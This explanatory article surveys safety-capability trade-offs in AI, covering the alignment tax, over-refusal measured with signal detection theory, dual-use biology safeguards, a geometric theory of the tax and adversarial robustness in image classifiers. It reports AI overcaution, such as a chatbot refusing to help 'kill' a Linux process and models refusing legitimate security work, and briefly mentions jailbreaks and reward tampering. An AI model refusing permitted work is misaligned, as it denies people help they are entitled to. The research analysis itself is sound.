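# Safety-capability trade-offs in AI that shrank or reversed: the recorded cases and what they imply for forecasts

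## What a safety-capability trade-off is and how its cost is measured

A safety-capability trade-off in artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when a measure that makes a model safer also makes it less capable or useful. For example, a language model may do worse on a mathematics test after its developers train it to refuse dangerous requests. It may also start refusing harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a well-known example from 2023, in which a user asked a chatbot how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a program on a computer). The chatbot declined to help anyone harm Linux processes "or any other living being".

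Some of these losses have shrunk as models and methods improved, a few have turned into gains, and others have persisted or returned. Telling these cases apart requires identifying the stage of a model's development at which safety measures are applied and the results researchers compare to calculate the loss.

### How developers train a language model, and where safety comes in

Developers make a language model in stages. During pretraining, they run text through a neural network (billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*) and adjust the network until it predicts well how a text continues. The result is called a base model, and it is awkward to use. In an example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor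 of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was made by training the same base model further, answered the question in two sentences and stopped.

That further training is called post-training. It usually begins with fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate good answers to a range of requests, written by people or generated by a stronger model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the standard recipe, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. First, 40 contractors wrote example answers for the fine-tuning step. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer.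 Finally, the researchers trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The three steps used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts respectively, a tiny amount of data compared with pretraining.

The reward model only approximates what people want. If developers optimize a model too heavily for the reward model's score, its answers get worse by other standards. Lambert lists over-refusal as one symptom.

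Safety training is any training stage meant to make a model decline harmful requests or behave as its developers intend. It can happen at different points in training. Developers can include refusals of dangerous requests in the fine-tuning examples, or have the people who rank answers prefer those that decline such requests. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes an earlier intervention, which adds synthetic text to the pretraining data. Other safety measures don't involve training the model. A developer may write rules into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, or install a safety classifier, a separate system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Any of these measures can have a safety cost, meaning a loss of capability or usefulness.

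### The alignment tax and the alignment bonus

Where the measure is safety training, the usual way to put a number on the cost is a subtraction. Researchers score the model on tests of general ability, train it for safety and score it again:

alignment tax = score before safety training − score after it

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax this way. A model whose score falls from 70 points to 66 has a tax of 4, and one whose score rises from 70 to 73 has a tax of −3. A negative tax is an alignment bonus. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) already discussed both taxes and bonuses when comparing coding scores with and without a long prompt that showed a polite, helpful and accurate assistant at work.

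Some definitions of the "safety tax" cannot record a gain. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets the tax on reasoning models to zero whenever the score rises, so a model that went from 70 to 73 gets the same tax as one that stayed at 70. Applying this floor to each test separately would also distort the average. A loss of 4 on one test and a gain of 4 on another would give a mean tax of 2, whereas plain subtraction gives zero. The definition works for showing that a method does no damage, but not for finding out whether a trade-off has reversed.

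The result of the subtraction also depends on which model is used for the "before" score. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses the pretrained model as the starting point in its formula, but its experiments start from the "Instruct" versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, which had already been post-trained. A base model can be so poor at answering questions that almost any post-training might raise its score, and the apparent gain would then come more from learning the question-and-answer format than from safety training.

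### Lost performance, development cost and delay

Test scores don't measure the money and time spent on safety. The phrase "alignment tax" originally meant more than lower test scores. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces it to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* still counts developer time and extra computing alongside lost performance. Jan Leike, who had co-led the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, separated these kinds of cost in a 2022 post, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

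Leike defines a performance tax as any drop in what the aligned model can do compared with an unaligned one. It can be expressed in benchmark scores, but Leike preferred to measure the extra computing needed at the time of use to recover the lost performance. If the aligned model matches the unaligned one only when it writes two answers to every request and keeps the better, it uses twice the computing and the tax is 100%. (Leike also gives the case of needing the best of four answers on a tenth of tasks and calls it a 40% tax. By the same calculation it should be 30%, since one of the four answers would have been needed anyway.) The advantage of this measure is that extra computing can be converted into money, unlike a two-point drop on a reading test.

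Development taxes cover researchers' time, computing and payments to the people who supply feedback. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, its base model, and that most of this cost would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one that is aligned well enough to release. It had been about nine months for GPT-3, and by the time of the post Leike thought three months would be enough because the team could reuse its data and code. Leike did not expect the delay to stay that short, because developers will need time to build new ways of supervising models once the models do work that people struggle to judge.

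How much each tax matters depends on the setting. Where several companies sell similar models, Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers can switch easily. For AI systems that do alignment research and have no competitors, a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax might be tolerable, but delay would still be harmful. *Alignment Pretraining* similarly argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to add to an existing pipeline and reduces capability only slightly.

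Most of the numbers measure performance. But Leike noted that benchmarks miss part of it, since a model that refuses legitimate requests performs worse for the people who make them, however well it scores in mathematics. Measuring that part requires two numbers.

### Moving along a curve and shifting it

Suppose a tester records how often two models refuse a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless requests that look alarming. The tester runs each model at a strict setting, where it refuses requests that seem even slightly suspicious, and at a lenient one. The figures below are invented.

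| Model and setting | Harmful requests declined | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, strict | 95% | 36% |
| Model A, lenient | 84% | 16% |
| Model B, strict | 98% | 17% |
| Model B, lenient | 95% | 9% |

A developer who switches model A from its strict setting to its lenient one can truthfully report that refusals of harmless requests have fallen by more than half, but the share of harmful requests that get through also rises from 5% to 16%. The model is no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. The developer has only moved along the same trade-off curve, which is the set of best combinations of safety and usefulness that a given model and method can reach. By contrast, switching from model A at its strict setting to model B at its lenient one cuts refusals of harmless requests from 36% to 9% without letting through even one more harmful request in a hundred,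 so the curve itself has shifted.

Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, gives each of these movements its own number. Write H for the share of harmful requests refused, F for the share of harmless ones refused, and z for the function that turns a percentage into a distance along the bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 16% about −1). Then

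d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The quantity d′ measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls the quantity c the refusal threshold, and the lower it is, the more the model refuses overall. Model A has a d′ of about 2 in both rows and model B has a d′ of about 3 in both, so only c changes within each model.

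Real models show the same split between separation and threshold. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models on the same requests under eight families of system prompt, each at three levels of explicitness. Separation depended overwhelmingly on the model, while the prompts mostly moved the threshold. As the instructions went from vague to explicit, and then to explicit with a default for doubtful cases, the average threshold (c) fell from 0.51 to 0.36, so the models refused more. Average separation (d′) went from 2.36 to 2.41, a difference within the noise. When rewriting a system prompt lowers over-refusal, then, the model has probably just moved along the same trade-off curve. The study counts a clarifying question as a non-refusal, and it tested its three most advanced models on only 28 to 30 requests each.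 Still, the threshold moved in the same direction in nearly every model.

A Pareto improvement is a change that improves safety or usefulness and worsens neither. Moving from A strict to B lenient is one. Moving from A lenient to B strict is not, because refusals of harmless requests rise by one point, even though B is plainly the better model. A stricter setting can therefore hide a better curve. Claude Sonnet 5 may be a real example. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on coding tests related to cybersecurity, but also over-refused more. That is not a Pareto improvement, and whether the curve shifted depends on the size of the two changes.

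### When a cost has really shrunk

It follows from the table that a trade-off has shrunk only if capability or usefulness recovered while safety held. The clearest way to measure this is to compare models at the same level of safety. For example, when both models decline 95% of harmful requests, model A refuses 36% of harmless ones and model B refuses 9%, a reduction of 27 percentage points. Likewise, if a model regains its lost points on mathematics tests but now complies with more dangerous requests, its developers have partly undone the safety training. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes from research on alignment taxes that evaluators should measure safety and utility together, and adds that they should not assume a loss of utility is unavoidable.

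Developers sometimes report both how safely a model responds to harmful requests and how often it over-refuses. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests, with over-refusal among the lowest of the company's recent models. A claim that covers both measures can pass the test, unlike a bare statement that a model refuses less.

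A safety-capability trade-off can disappear for several reasons, and the reasons matter for forecasts because one may continue after another stops. The model may be larger. In experiments by Askell and colleagues, a prompt that lowered the coding scores of small models raised those of the largest. The data may be better, for instance because developers add harmless requests that contain words like "kill", together with proper answers. Lambert describes changing the training data as the accepted remedy for over-refusal. The training method may also be better. Both *SAVeR²* and *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* remove the part of each safety update that would damage other skills.

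A measured cost can also shrink when the real cost has not, because the test has changed or become saturated, meaning that nearly every model gets nearly full marks. On a saturated capability test, subtracting one score from the other gives a cost close to zero whatever safety training has done. A saturated safety test cannot show whether safety held. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on LessWrong, called Anthropic's test of plainly harmful requests saturated at 99.78%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.05% for the earlier Sonnet 4.5 to 0.23%. Because the safety score had so little room to rise, it is hard to tell whether the extra refusals came with any gain in safety. Developers respond to saturated tests by writing harder ones, as Anthropic (2026) did for Claude Opus 4.6. A score on the new test cannot be subtracted from a score on the old one, so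 a fair comparison requires running the older model on the new test as well.

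## Three readings of the record: temporary flaws, lasting conflict, or unreliable measurement

People who study trade-offs between safety and capability disagree about what causes them. Some blame immature methods and expect larger models, better data and more careful training to remove the trade-offs. Others think part of the conflict is inherent in the tasks, so no method can remove it. Still others doubt that the published record can show which of these views is right.

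### Costs as flaws of immature methods

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, which Cameron Berg posted on LessWrong in 2024, is an early statement of the optimistic reading. Alignment researchers had long expected a safe system to be less capable than an equally advanced unsafe one. The post argues that alignment work can instead make a system more capable, in which case even developers who don't care about safety would adopt it.

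Its main example is RLHF, which researchers developed as an alignment technique and which makes the answers of leading models less toxic and dangerous. The leading labs have all adopted it, in the post's view because a model without it couldn't compete, and probably not out of concern about catastrophe. The post argues that a technique companies adopt for commercial reasons can't be a net cost to them. It also compares GPT-4 with its base model. The aligned version is far better behaved and far more useful, whereas an alignment tax would be expected to make it less useful.

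The post quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper that found safety training reduced capabilities only in models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). According to the paper, "behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability". Larger models learn new skills from fewer examples and forget less of what they knew. On this view, they should be able to learn safe behavior with little loss of other skills, just as they can learn another programming language.

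Telling harmful requests from harmless ones looks like such a skill too. A model that judges requests by alarming words will refuse a programmer who asks how to kill a Linux process, and may well help a poisoner who asks politely. A model that works out what each person wants can make fewer errors of both kinds, which means a higher d′.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* suggests how much room there is for improvement. Models refused legitimate requests from people defending computer systems 2.72 times as often when the requests contained security keywords as when they made the same request in neutral words. The refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them. The extra refusals associated with keywords can't have added much safety, since an attacker could get the same help by rephrasing.

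Optimists can also argue that safety alone doesn't determine the size of the capability loss, because it depends on how developers train the model. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) reports on a method that filters safety updates to protect other skills. Most losses on general tests stayed within 1%, and the worst was 2.67%. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) locates the conflict in particular parts of the network. When safety training targeted the most conflict-prone parts of a Mistral model, the model scored 27.78% on MMLU, a four-option exam on which guessing earns 25%. Correcting for updates that pull against each other raised the score to 51.43%, and training the least conflict-prone parts with the same correction gave 53.46%. *Alignment Pretraining* also reports a marginal effect on general capabilities, which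 the researchers hoped to fix with minor changes.

The post claims that a good technique shifts the whole trade-off curve, though developers may still have to give up some performance for some safety. It calls its own idea "fairly speculative and optimistic" and says RLHF probably won't scale.

The main objection appeared in the comments. RLHF teaches two things at once, because the people who rate answers tend to reward both helpful and harmless ones. The commenter imagined telling the raters to care only about helpfulness, and expected the resulting model to be at least as capable, probably more so. Some invented scores show why this matters:

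| Model | Score on a capability test |
|---|---|
| Base model | 60 |
| Trained for helpfulness only | 75 |
| Trained for helpfulness and harmlessness | 73 |

Subtracting the first score from the last gives an alignment bonus of 13 points. But harmlessness training lowered the score by 2 points, and helpfulness training more than made up for the loss. Every lab uses RLHF, which shows that the combined training is worth having, but not that the safety part alone makes up for the points it loses.

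The reply under the post was that the capability gain is an integral part of RLHF, and that GPT-4 differs from its base model in much more than its refusal to say rude things. That is true, but it doesn't show which part of the training produced the gain. Finding out requires the model in the middle row, which a comparison of GPT-4 with its base model leaves out.

The post's other prominent example is a reported fourfold improvement by OpenAI's o1 on a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). The post attributes this improvement to rewarding each step of the model's reasoning, but a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied in its public documentation that it trained o1 this way.

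Another commenter argued that an alignment bonus, even if real, might not extend to far more powerful systems. Alignment work could make today's AI more useful on average while a safe version of such a system remained much harder to build than a dangerous one. The person replying agreed. A bonus in chatbots is therefore weak evidence about the systems that worry alignment researchers most.

The optimistic reading, that these trade-offs are temporary flaws, can be tested against the record. If it is right, the capability loss from a safety technique should be largest when the technique is new and shrink in later versions. The loss should also be smaller in larger models, and refusals of harmless requests should drop without a rise in compliance with harmful ones. A loss that stayed level through several generations of models and methods would be evidence against this reading.

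### Conflict where the useful skill is the dangerous one

One result in *Defensive Refusal Bias* fits the optimistic reading less well. Models refused more often when users said they had permission to do the security work. The extra refusals may just reflect poor judgment by the models, but an attacker can make the same claim, and no model can verify it from the text alone, however well it reads.

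The dual-use argument applies to fields where the same knowledge can be used for valuable work or for harm. Legitimate and malicious users can send the same request, and a developer who sees only the request has to treat them alike. If the possible harm is bad enough to justify withholding the answer, legitimate users lose it as well. That loss comes from the overlap between the tasks, so a better training method won't remove it.

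The standard cases come from biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, researchers isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) makes the general point that malicious actors might misuse "the same capabilities that make AI so promising for scientists and innovators".

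Anthropic blocks two kinds of biology request on its Claude Fable 5 model, and the optimists are probably right about the first. These requests are very likely harmless but fall within a safety margin around the dangerous ones, so a more precise classifier can let them through. An update in August 2026 cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a less capable model answers instead, by about 85%. The second kind is dual-use and includes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. The update left those blocked, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

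The weakest premise is that the developer sees only the request, since a developer can also check who is asking. Anthropic has a program that gives life science professionals models with more permissive safeguards, and it says it will consider ways to open up dual-use work in biology and cyberdefense. Such programs restore part of the lost capability but add paperwork and delay. People who can't prove their credentials get none of it back, and automatic switching to another model still applies to the later Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

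Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, give a mathematical relative of this argument. They consider a developer who fine-tunes a model on a mixture of task data and safety data. Write λ for the weight on the safety data, D(x) for how often a prompt x occurs in it, and KL(x) for how much the two datasets disagree about the right answer to x. Under their assumptions,

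capability loss ≤ λ × the sum of D(x) × KL(x) over all prompts x that occur in both datasets

Prompts that occur in only one dataset add nothing to the sum. A programming course and a set of refusals about poisons should therefore hardly interfere with each other, but a toxicology course and the same refusals might interfere a lot. In experiments with Llama 2 7B, the capability loss was smallest for a dataset of code edits, which had little in common with the safety data.

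This is weaker support for a lasting conflict than the title suggests. The theorem gives an upper bound on the loss but no lower bound, so it doesn't prove that any loss has to occur. The "safety" data in the experiments consisted of general instructions, such as summarizing and reasoning tasks, so the experiments tested the effect of overlapping prompts but not refusals.

If the dual-use argument is right, safety measures should reduce performance very little on most skills and a lot in a few fields. The losses should also appear late, because a developer can let a model answer freely while it is too weak to help with a weapon. We could then infer little about virology from shrinking losses in school mathematics.

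### A geometric account of the conflict

Which skills conflict with safety, and by how much? Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, turns the question into one about angles.

A language model represents a piece of text internally as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, which one can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Young assumes that certain directions in this space have meanings. Moving the point along the safety direction makes the model's internal state safer. Each capability also has a direction, the one in which a small move raises the score for that capability fastest. The capability directions and all their combinations form the capability subspace.

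Safety training shifts the model's internal states. Developers usually penalize a model for drifting far from the original, so Young gives the shift a maximum length, B. To find the tax rate, draw an arrow of length 1 in the safety direction, find the shadow (the projection) that it casts on the capability subspace, and square the length of the shadow:

τ = ‖Pv‖²

Here v is the arrow and P is the operation that casts the shadow. With a single capability, the whole picture fits on a sheet of paper. If the angle between the safety and capability directions is α, the shadow has length cos α, so

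τ = cos² α

At 0° the arrow lies along the capability direction, so its shadow is as long as the arrow and the rate is 1. At 60° the shadow is half as long as the arrow and the rate is 0.25. At 90° there is no shadow and the rate is 0.

A rate τ of 0.25 means that a quarter of the safety direction's squared length lies inside the capability subspace, not that a model loses 25% of its test score. By Pythagoras's theorem, the part outside has length √(1 − τ), and a developer can move along that part without affecting capability. This rate corresponds to an angle of 60° and gives √0.75, or about 0.87, so about 87% of the largest possible safety gain requires no loss of capability.

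Squaring also removes the sign, which matters a good deal here. By Young's definitions, one unit of movement in the safety direction changes capability by cos α, and that number can be positive or negative:

| Angle | Change in capability per unit moved toward safety | Tax rate | Share of the maximum safety gain available at no capability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1 | 1 | 0% |
| 60° | +0.5 | 0.25 | 87% |
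| 90° | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.25 | 87% |
| 180° | −1 | 1 | 0% |

At 0° and 60°, safety and capability rise together, which is an alignment bonus. The last column is 0% at 0° only because no move can raise safety while holding capability still. A loss appears only beyond 90°. Young says a rate of 1 means that any gain in safety requires a loss of capability, but under these definitions that is true at 180° but not at 0°. The description would make sense if the arrow pointed toward dangerous knowledge and training moved the model away from it. Elsewhere in the paper, Young derives a "negative tax" for the case where improving capability also improves safety. The rate is best read as a measure of entanglement, and forecasting losses also requires the sign.

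The full trade-off curve, with S for the safety gain and C for the change in capability, is

S = C cos α + sin α √(B² − C²)

For example, with an angle of 120° and a maximum shift of 1, the largest possible safety gain is 1, and reaching it lowers capability by half a unit. A developer who settles for a gain of 0.87 loses no capability, so the entire loss comes from the last 13% of the safety gain.

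Young also derives how the tax rate should change as models grow. A model stores more features than it has dimensions, so even unrelated features have slightly overlapping directions. A wider model has more room to spread them out. If the directions of unrelated capabilities are random, each one adds 1/d to the tax rate on average, where d is the number of dimensions. A hundred of them would add about 0.024 in a model with 4,096 dimensions and 0.006 in one with 16,384. A capability whose overlap with safety comes from the tasks themselves would add the same amount at any width, for example 0.25 if the angle is 60°. Young calls this part the irreducible tax. The part from accidental overlap also stays constant if the number of capabilities grows in proportion to the width.

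Young's candidates for an irreducible tax include persuasive writing and advanced chemistry. Good persuaders and manipulators both have to model what readers believe, choose framings that move them and anticipate their objections. Young concludes that optimists and pessimists about scale may both be right, about different capabilities. Researchers could tell these capabilities apart by measuring the rate for each task across a family of models of different widths. A rate that falls with width would indicate an accidental overlap, while a rate that levels off would indicate a lasting one. Young leaves this experiment to future work.

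This theory has not yet been tested. Young shows that several earlier findings fit it, including the small losses from null-space training, but adds, "We do not claim these as evidence". Any theory that allows for everything between full conflict and full independence would fit them equally well. The theory also assumes that linear directions capture safety and capability, that training changes the model only a little, and that developers have picked the right safety direction. It covers average requests but not jailbreaks. Conclusions of this kind hold only as long as their assumptions do. For image classifiers, for example, researchers proved a trade-off and later partly escaped it.

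Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, give a reason to doubt that safety has its own separate direction in a model's weights. They compared the weights of five small open models before and after alignment and identified the directions of greatest change. Then they fine-tuned the aligned models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful examples, keeping only the part of each update that lay along those directions. The directions amplified whatever the model was learning. They improved mathematics more than random directions did when the data was mathematical, and increased harmfulness when the data was harmful.

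In a further test, a fifth of the training data was harmful and the rest was mathematics. Removing the alignment directions from the update reduced harmfulness, but mathematics performance also fell, and by more than when the researchers removed random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is "highly entangled with the general learning components of the model". That favors a lasting conflict, though it fits poorly with a theory built on a separate safety direction. But the models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and an optimist would expect small models to be the most entangled.

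In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) added directions for seven behaviors, including refusal and flattery, to the internal states of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj then checked whether the angle between two behaviors' directions predicted how much steering one would change the other. The angle was only a modest predictor. The test is indirect because it compares behaviors with each other rather than safety with a capability such as mathematics. Still, the result suggests that developers are some way from being able to calculate the tax before they train a model, as Young hoped.

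### Doubts about the record itself

The skeptical reading is simpler. It holds that the known cases are a poor sample, because people are more likely to notice a trade-off that reversed than one that persisted. It also holds that tests change from one model to the next and that small choices of method can decide the result.

The choice of metric can change which model looks safer. Researchers usually measure safety by the share of attacks that succeed, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Models that reason before they answer looked safer than ordinary ones by this measure. *When Does Chain of Thought Improve Safety* (2026) used a measure that also penalizes refusals of harmless requests, and the reasoning models looked less safe than ordinary ones.

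The measured trade-off also depends on the model. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tested SafeLoRA, a fine-tuning method meant to preserve safety. On Llama models, it improved safety but consistently lowered capability. Qwen models, which this research has studied less, mostly showed only slight trade-offs, and one lost both safety and accuracy. Testing only Llama would have made the trade-off look more general than it was.

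A finding of "no capability loss" also depends on which tests were run. Raj selected steering strengths that kept losses on three standard tests within one percentage point. On fresh questions from the same tests, only 37.5% of these settings both kept their effect on behavior and stayed within the limit. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did. The standard was strict, since even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to stay within the limit. Some settings that protected scores on the three tests still damaged skills the tests didn't cover.

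Studies of the trade-off measure different things. *EvalSafetyGap* lists work on models that over-optimize or tamper with their reward, on evaluations that control for answer length, and on averaging the weights of two models, and notes that each captures a different aspect of the trade-off. If the skeptics are right, estimates of what is supposed to be the same trade-off will keep varying, and some reversals will disappear when someone runs the older model on the newer test. Their doubts apply less to experiments in which a researcher trains one model in two ways and gives both versions the same tests, because the results show something about that model regardless of the rest of the literature.

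### Where the readings part

The disagreement comes down to four questions:

1. **Does size reduce the cost?** Optimists expect larger models to pay less almost everywhere. On Young's account, this happens only where safety and a skill overlap by accident. Telling the two apart takes a family of models that differ in size and little else.
2. **Do better methods reduce it?** Nearly everyone expects some reduction, so the dispute is about the remainder. If the conflict is built in, successive methods should run into a floor in dual-use fields, even as losses elsewhere approach zero.
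3. **Did over-refusal fall without a loss of safety?** If safety slipped, the optimists lose their most visible success.
4. **Do costs return when models gain dangerous capabilities?** An optimist can accept a sudden rise, provided it fades as safeguards become more precise. The dual-use argument implies that part of it will remain, and that this part will grow as models become capable of more things worth withholding.

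## Robust image classifiers: a trade-off that was proved and then partly escaped

The longest record of a safety measure lowering accuracy comes from image classifiers. In 2018 researchers proved that, under certain conditions, no training method could avoid the loss. Others have since tested whether real images meet those conditions and how much of the loss better training can remove.

### Adversarial examples and the price of resisting them

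An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to fool a classifier. People may not notice the change, yet the classifier can confidently label a horse as a truck. In the most studied form, the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than 8 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. Researchers usually test on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained an ordinary classifier that got 92.20% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images right and 0.00% of attacked ones.

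The standard defense is adversarial training. At each step, the computer searches for the allowed change δ that most increases the classifier's error on an image x with label y, then adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to reduce that error:

minimize over θ: the average over images of [ max over δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

This raised accuracy on attacked images (robust accuracy) from zero to 41.93%, but accuracy on unaltered images (ordinary accuracy) fell by 12.6 points to 79.57%. When Tsipras and colleagues made half of each training batch unaltered images, ordinary accuracy recovered to 84.72% but robust accuracy fell to 37.56%, so the change only traded some robust accuracy for ordinary accuracy.

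A loss of accuracy like this can keep a defense out of use. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car, which passes ordinary street signs all day but rarely one altered to fool its classifier. The car's designer may well choose a more accurate classifier over a more robust one.

Even in 2018, robust training did not always reduce ordinary accuracy. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, training against small changes to the images raised robust accuracy from 29.45% to 95.05%, while ordinary accuracy stayed at about 99.3%. Ordinary accuracy fell on MNIST only when the attacker could make larger changes.

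### The theorem of 2018

Tsipras and colleagues suspected that the loss was more than a flaw in the training method, and built a simple artificial task in which they could prove it. Each example belongs to one of two classes, A or B, and has two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, points to the right class with probability p.
- Each of d weak features is a random number with a spread (standard deviation) of 1. Its average is +η for class A and −η for class B, where η is tiny.

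With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature points to the right class only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01 around +0.03 or −0.03, depending on the class, so its sign is right more than 99% of the time. If the strong feature is right 95% of the time, a classifier trained for high accuracy should therefore rely on the weak ones.

Now let an attacker shift every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. That is too little to flip the strong feature, but it moves the average of the weak ones from +0.03 to −0.03. An attacked A has exactly the weak features of an ordinary B. The theorem puts a limit on every possible classifier for this task:

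robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × ordinary error rate

With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so a classifier with 1% ordinary error can have at most 19% robust accuracy. The limit rises to 76% at 4% error and 95% at 5% error. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches the 95% limit.

An example whose strong feature points to A and whose weak features point to B shows why. Without an attacker, it is a B with a misleading strong feature, as 5% of Bs are. With an attacker, it is an A with flipped weak features, as 95% of As are. The two look identical, so the classifier has to treat them alike, however much training data it has. Answering "A" in a share q of such cases raises robust accuracy by 95% × q and ordinary error by 5% × q, a ratio of 19 to 1. The ratio is far worse where strong and weak features agree.

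### Do real images meet the theorem's conditions?

The artificial attack is unusually powerful because it turns nearly all the evidence in an example into evidence for the other class. Even an ideal observer who knew everything about the task would be fooled. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objected that the altered examples are not proper adversarial examples under its own definition. By contrast, a person looking at an attacked photograph of a horse usually still sees a horse.

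Yang and colleagues turned this objection into a measurement. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel and searched four datasets for the closest pairs of images from different classes. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the attack on CIFAR-10 can move an image by 0.031. The closest pair of training images from different classes was 0.212 apart, nearly seven times as far. The tightest case was SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the distance was 0.094, or three times the reach of the attack. (That figure leaves out three duplicate or very noisy images. Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, needed a similar cleanup.)

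If classes are at least 2r apart and the attacker can move an image by less than r, there is a classifier that labels every image correctly, even after an attack. It assigns each image to the class of the nearest possible unaltered image. An altered image of a horse is less than r from an unaltered one and more than r from every unaltered image of another class, so the classifier still labels it a horse. This argument doesn't apply to the 2018 theorem, whose classes overlap because the random features can take any value and the strong feature is sometimes wrong.

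So the proof was correct, but its assumptions did not describe these datasets. Tsipras and colleagues had been fairly careful, writing that robustness "may" conflict with accuracy and that even where a perfect classifier exists, the best available models might still depend on fragile features.

The existence result also has limits. Yang and colleagues measured only the images in the datasets, and nobody has the complete list of possible images that the perfect classifier would consult. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for some tasks, a fully robust classifier exists and an ordinary one is easy to learn, but learning the robust one takes far more data.

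The classifiers that Yang and colleagues trained showed the same problem. Their most robust CIFAR-10 model used TRADES, a method from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. TRADES rests on a simple split:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of images that the classifier gets right until an attacker alters them slightly. Developers choose how heavily training penalizes it. On new images, the model had 15.5% ordinary error and 35.9% boundary error, which leaves 48.6% robust accuracy. Its ordinary accuracy on its training images was 98.9%, so it generalized poorly.

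Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, raised the model's robust accuracy to 52.3% and slightly raised its ordinary accuracy. In a TRADES model for house numbers, dropout raised ordinary accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it raised ordinary accuracy but slightly lowered robust accuracy.

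### What extra data recovered

If the trouble is poor generalization, more data should help. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, studied a simple task with d features in which n₀ examples are enough for fair ordinary accuracy. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, robust accuracy takes more examples by a factor of

ε² √(d/n₀)

where ε is the size of the attack. With ε = 0.4, ten examples and ten million features, the factor is 160. But Carmon and colleagues proved that the additional examples don't need labels. Robustness mostly means giving the same answer to an image and its near copies, and a classifier can learn that without being told what the image shows.

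The method, robust self-training, first trains an ordinary classifier on the labeled images, then uses it to guess labels for many unlabeled ones, and finally runs robust training on both sets. The CIFAR-10 experiment added 500,000 unlabeled images to the 50,000 labeled ones. On images of house numbers, replacing the guessed labels with true ones improved accuracy by at most one point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently found that unlabeled images provided over 95% of the robustness gain that the same number of labeled images did.

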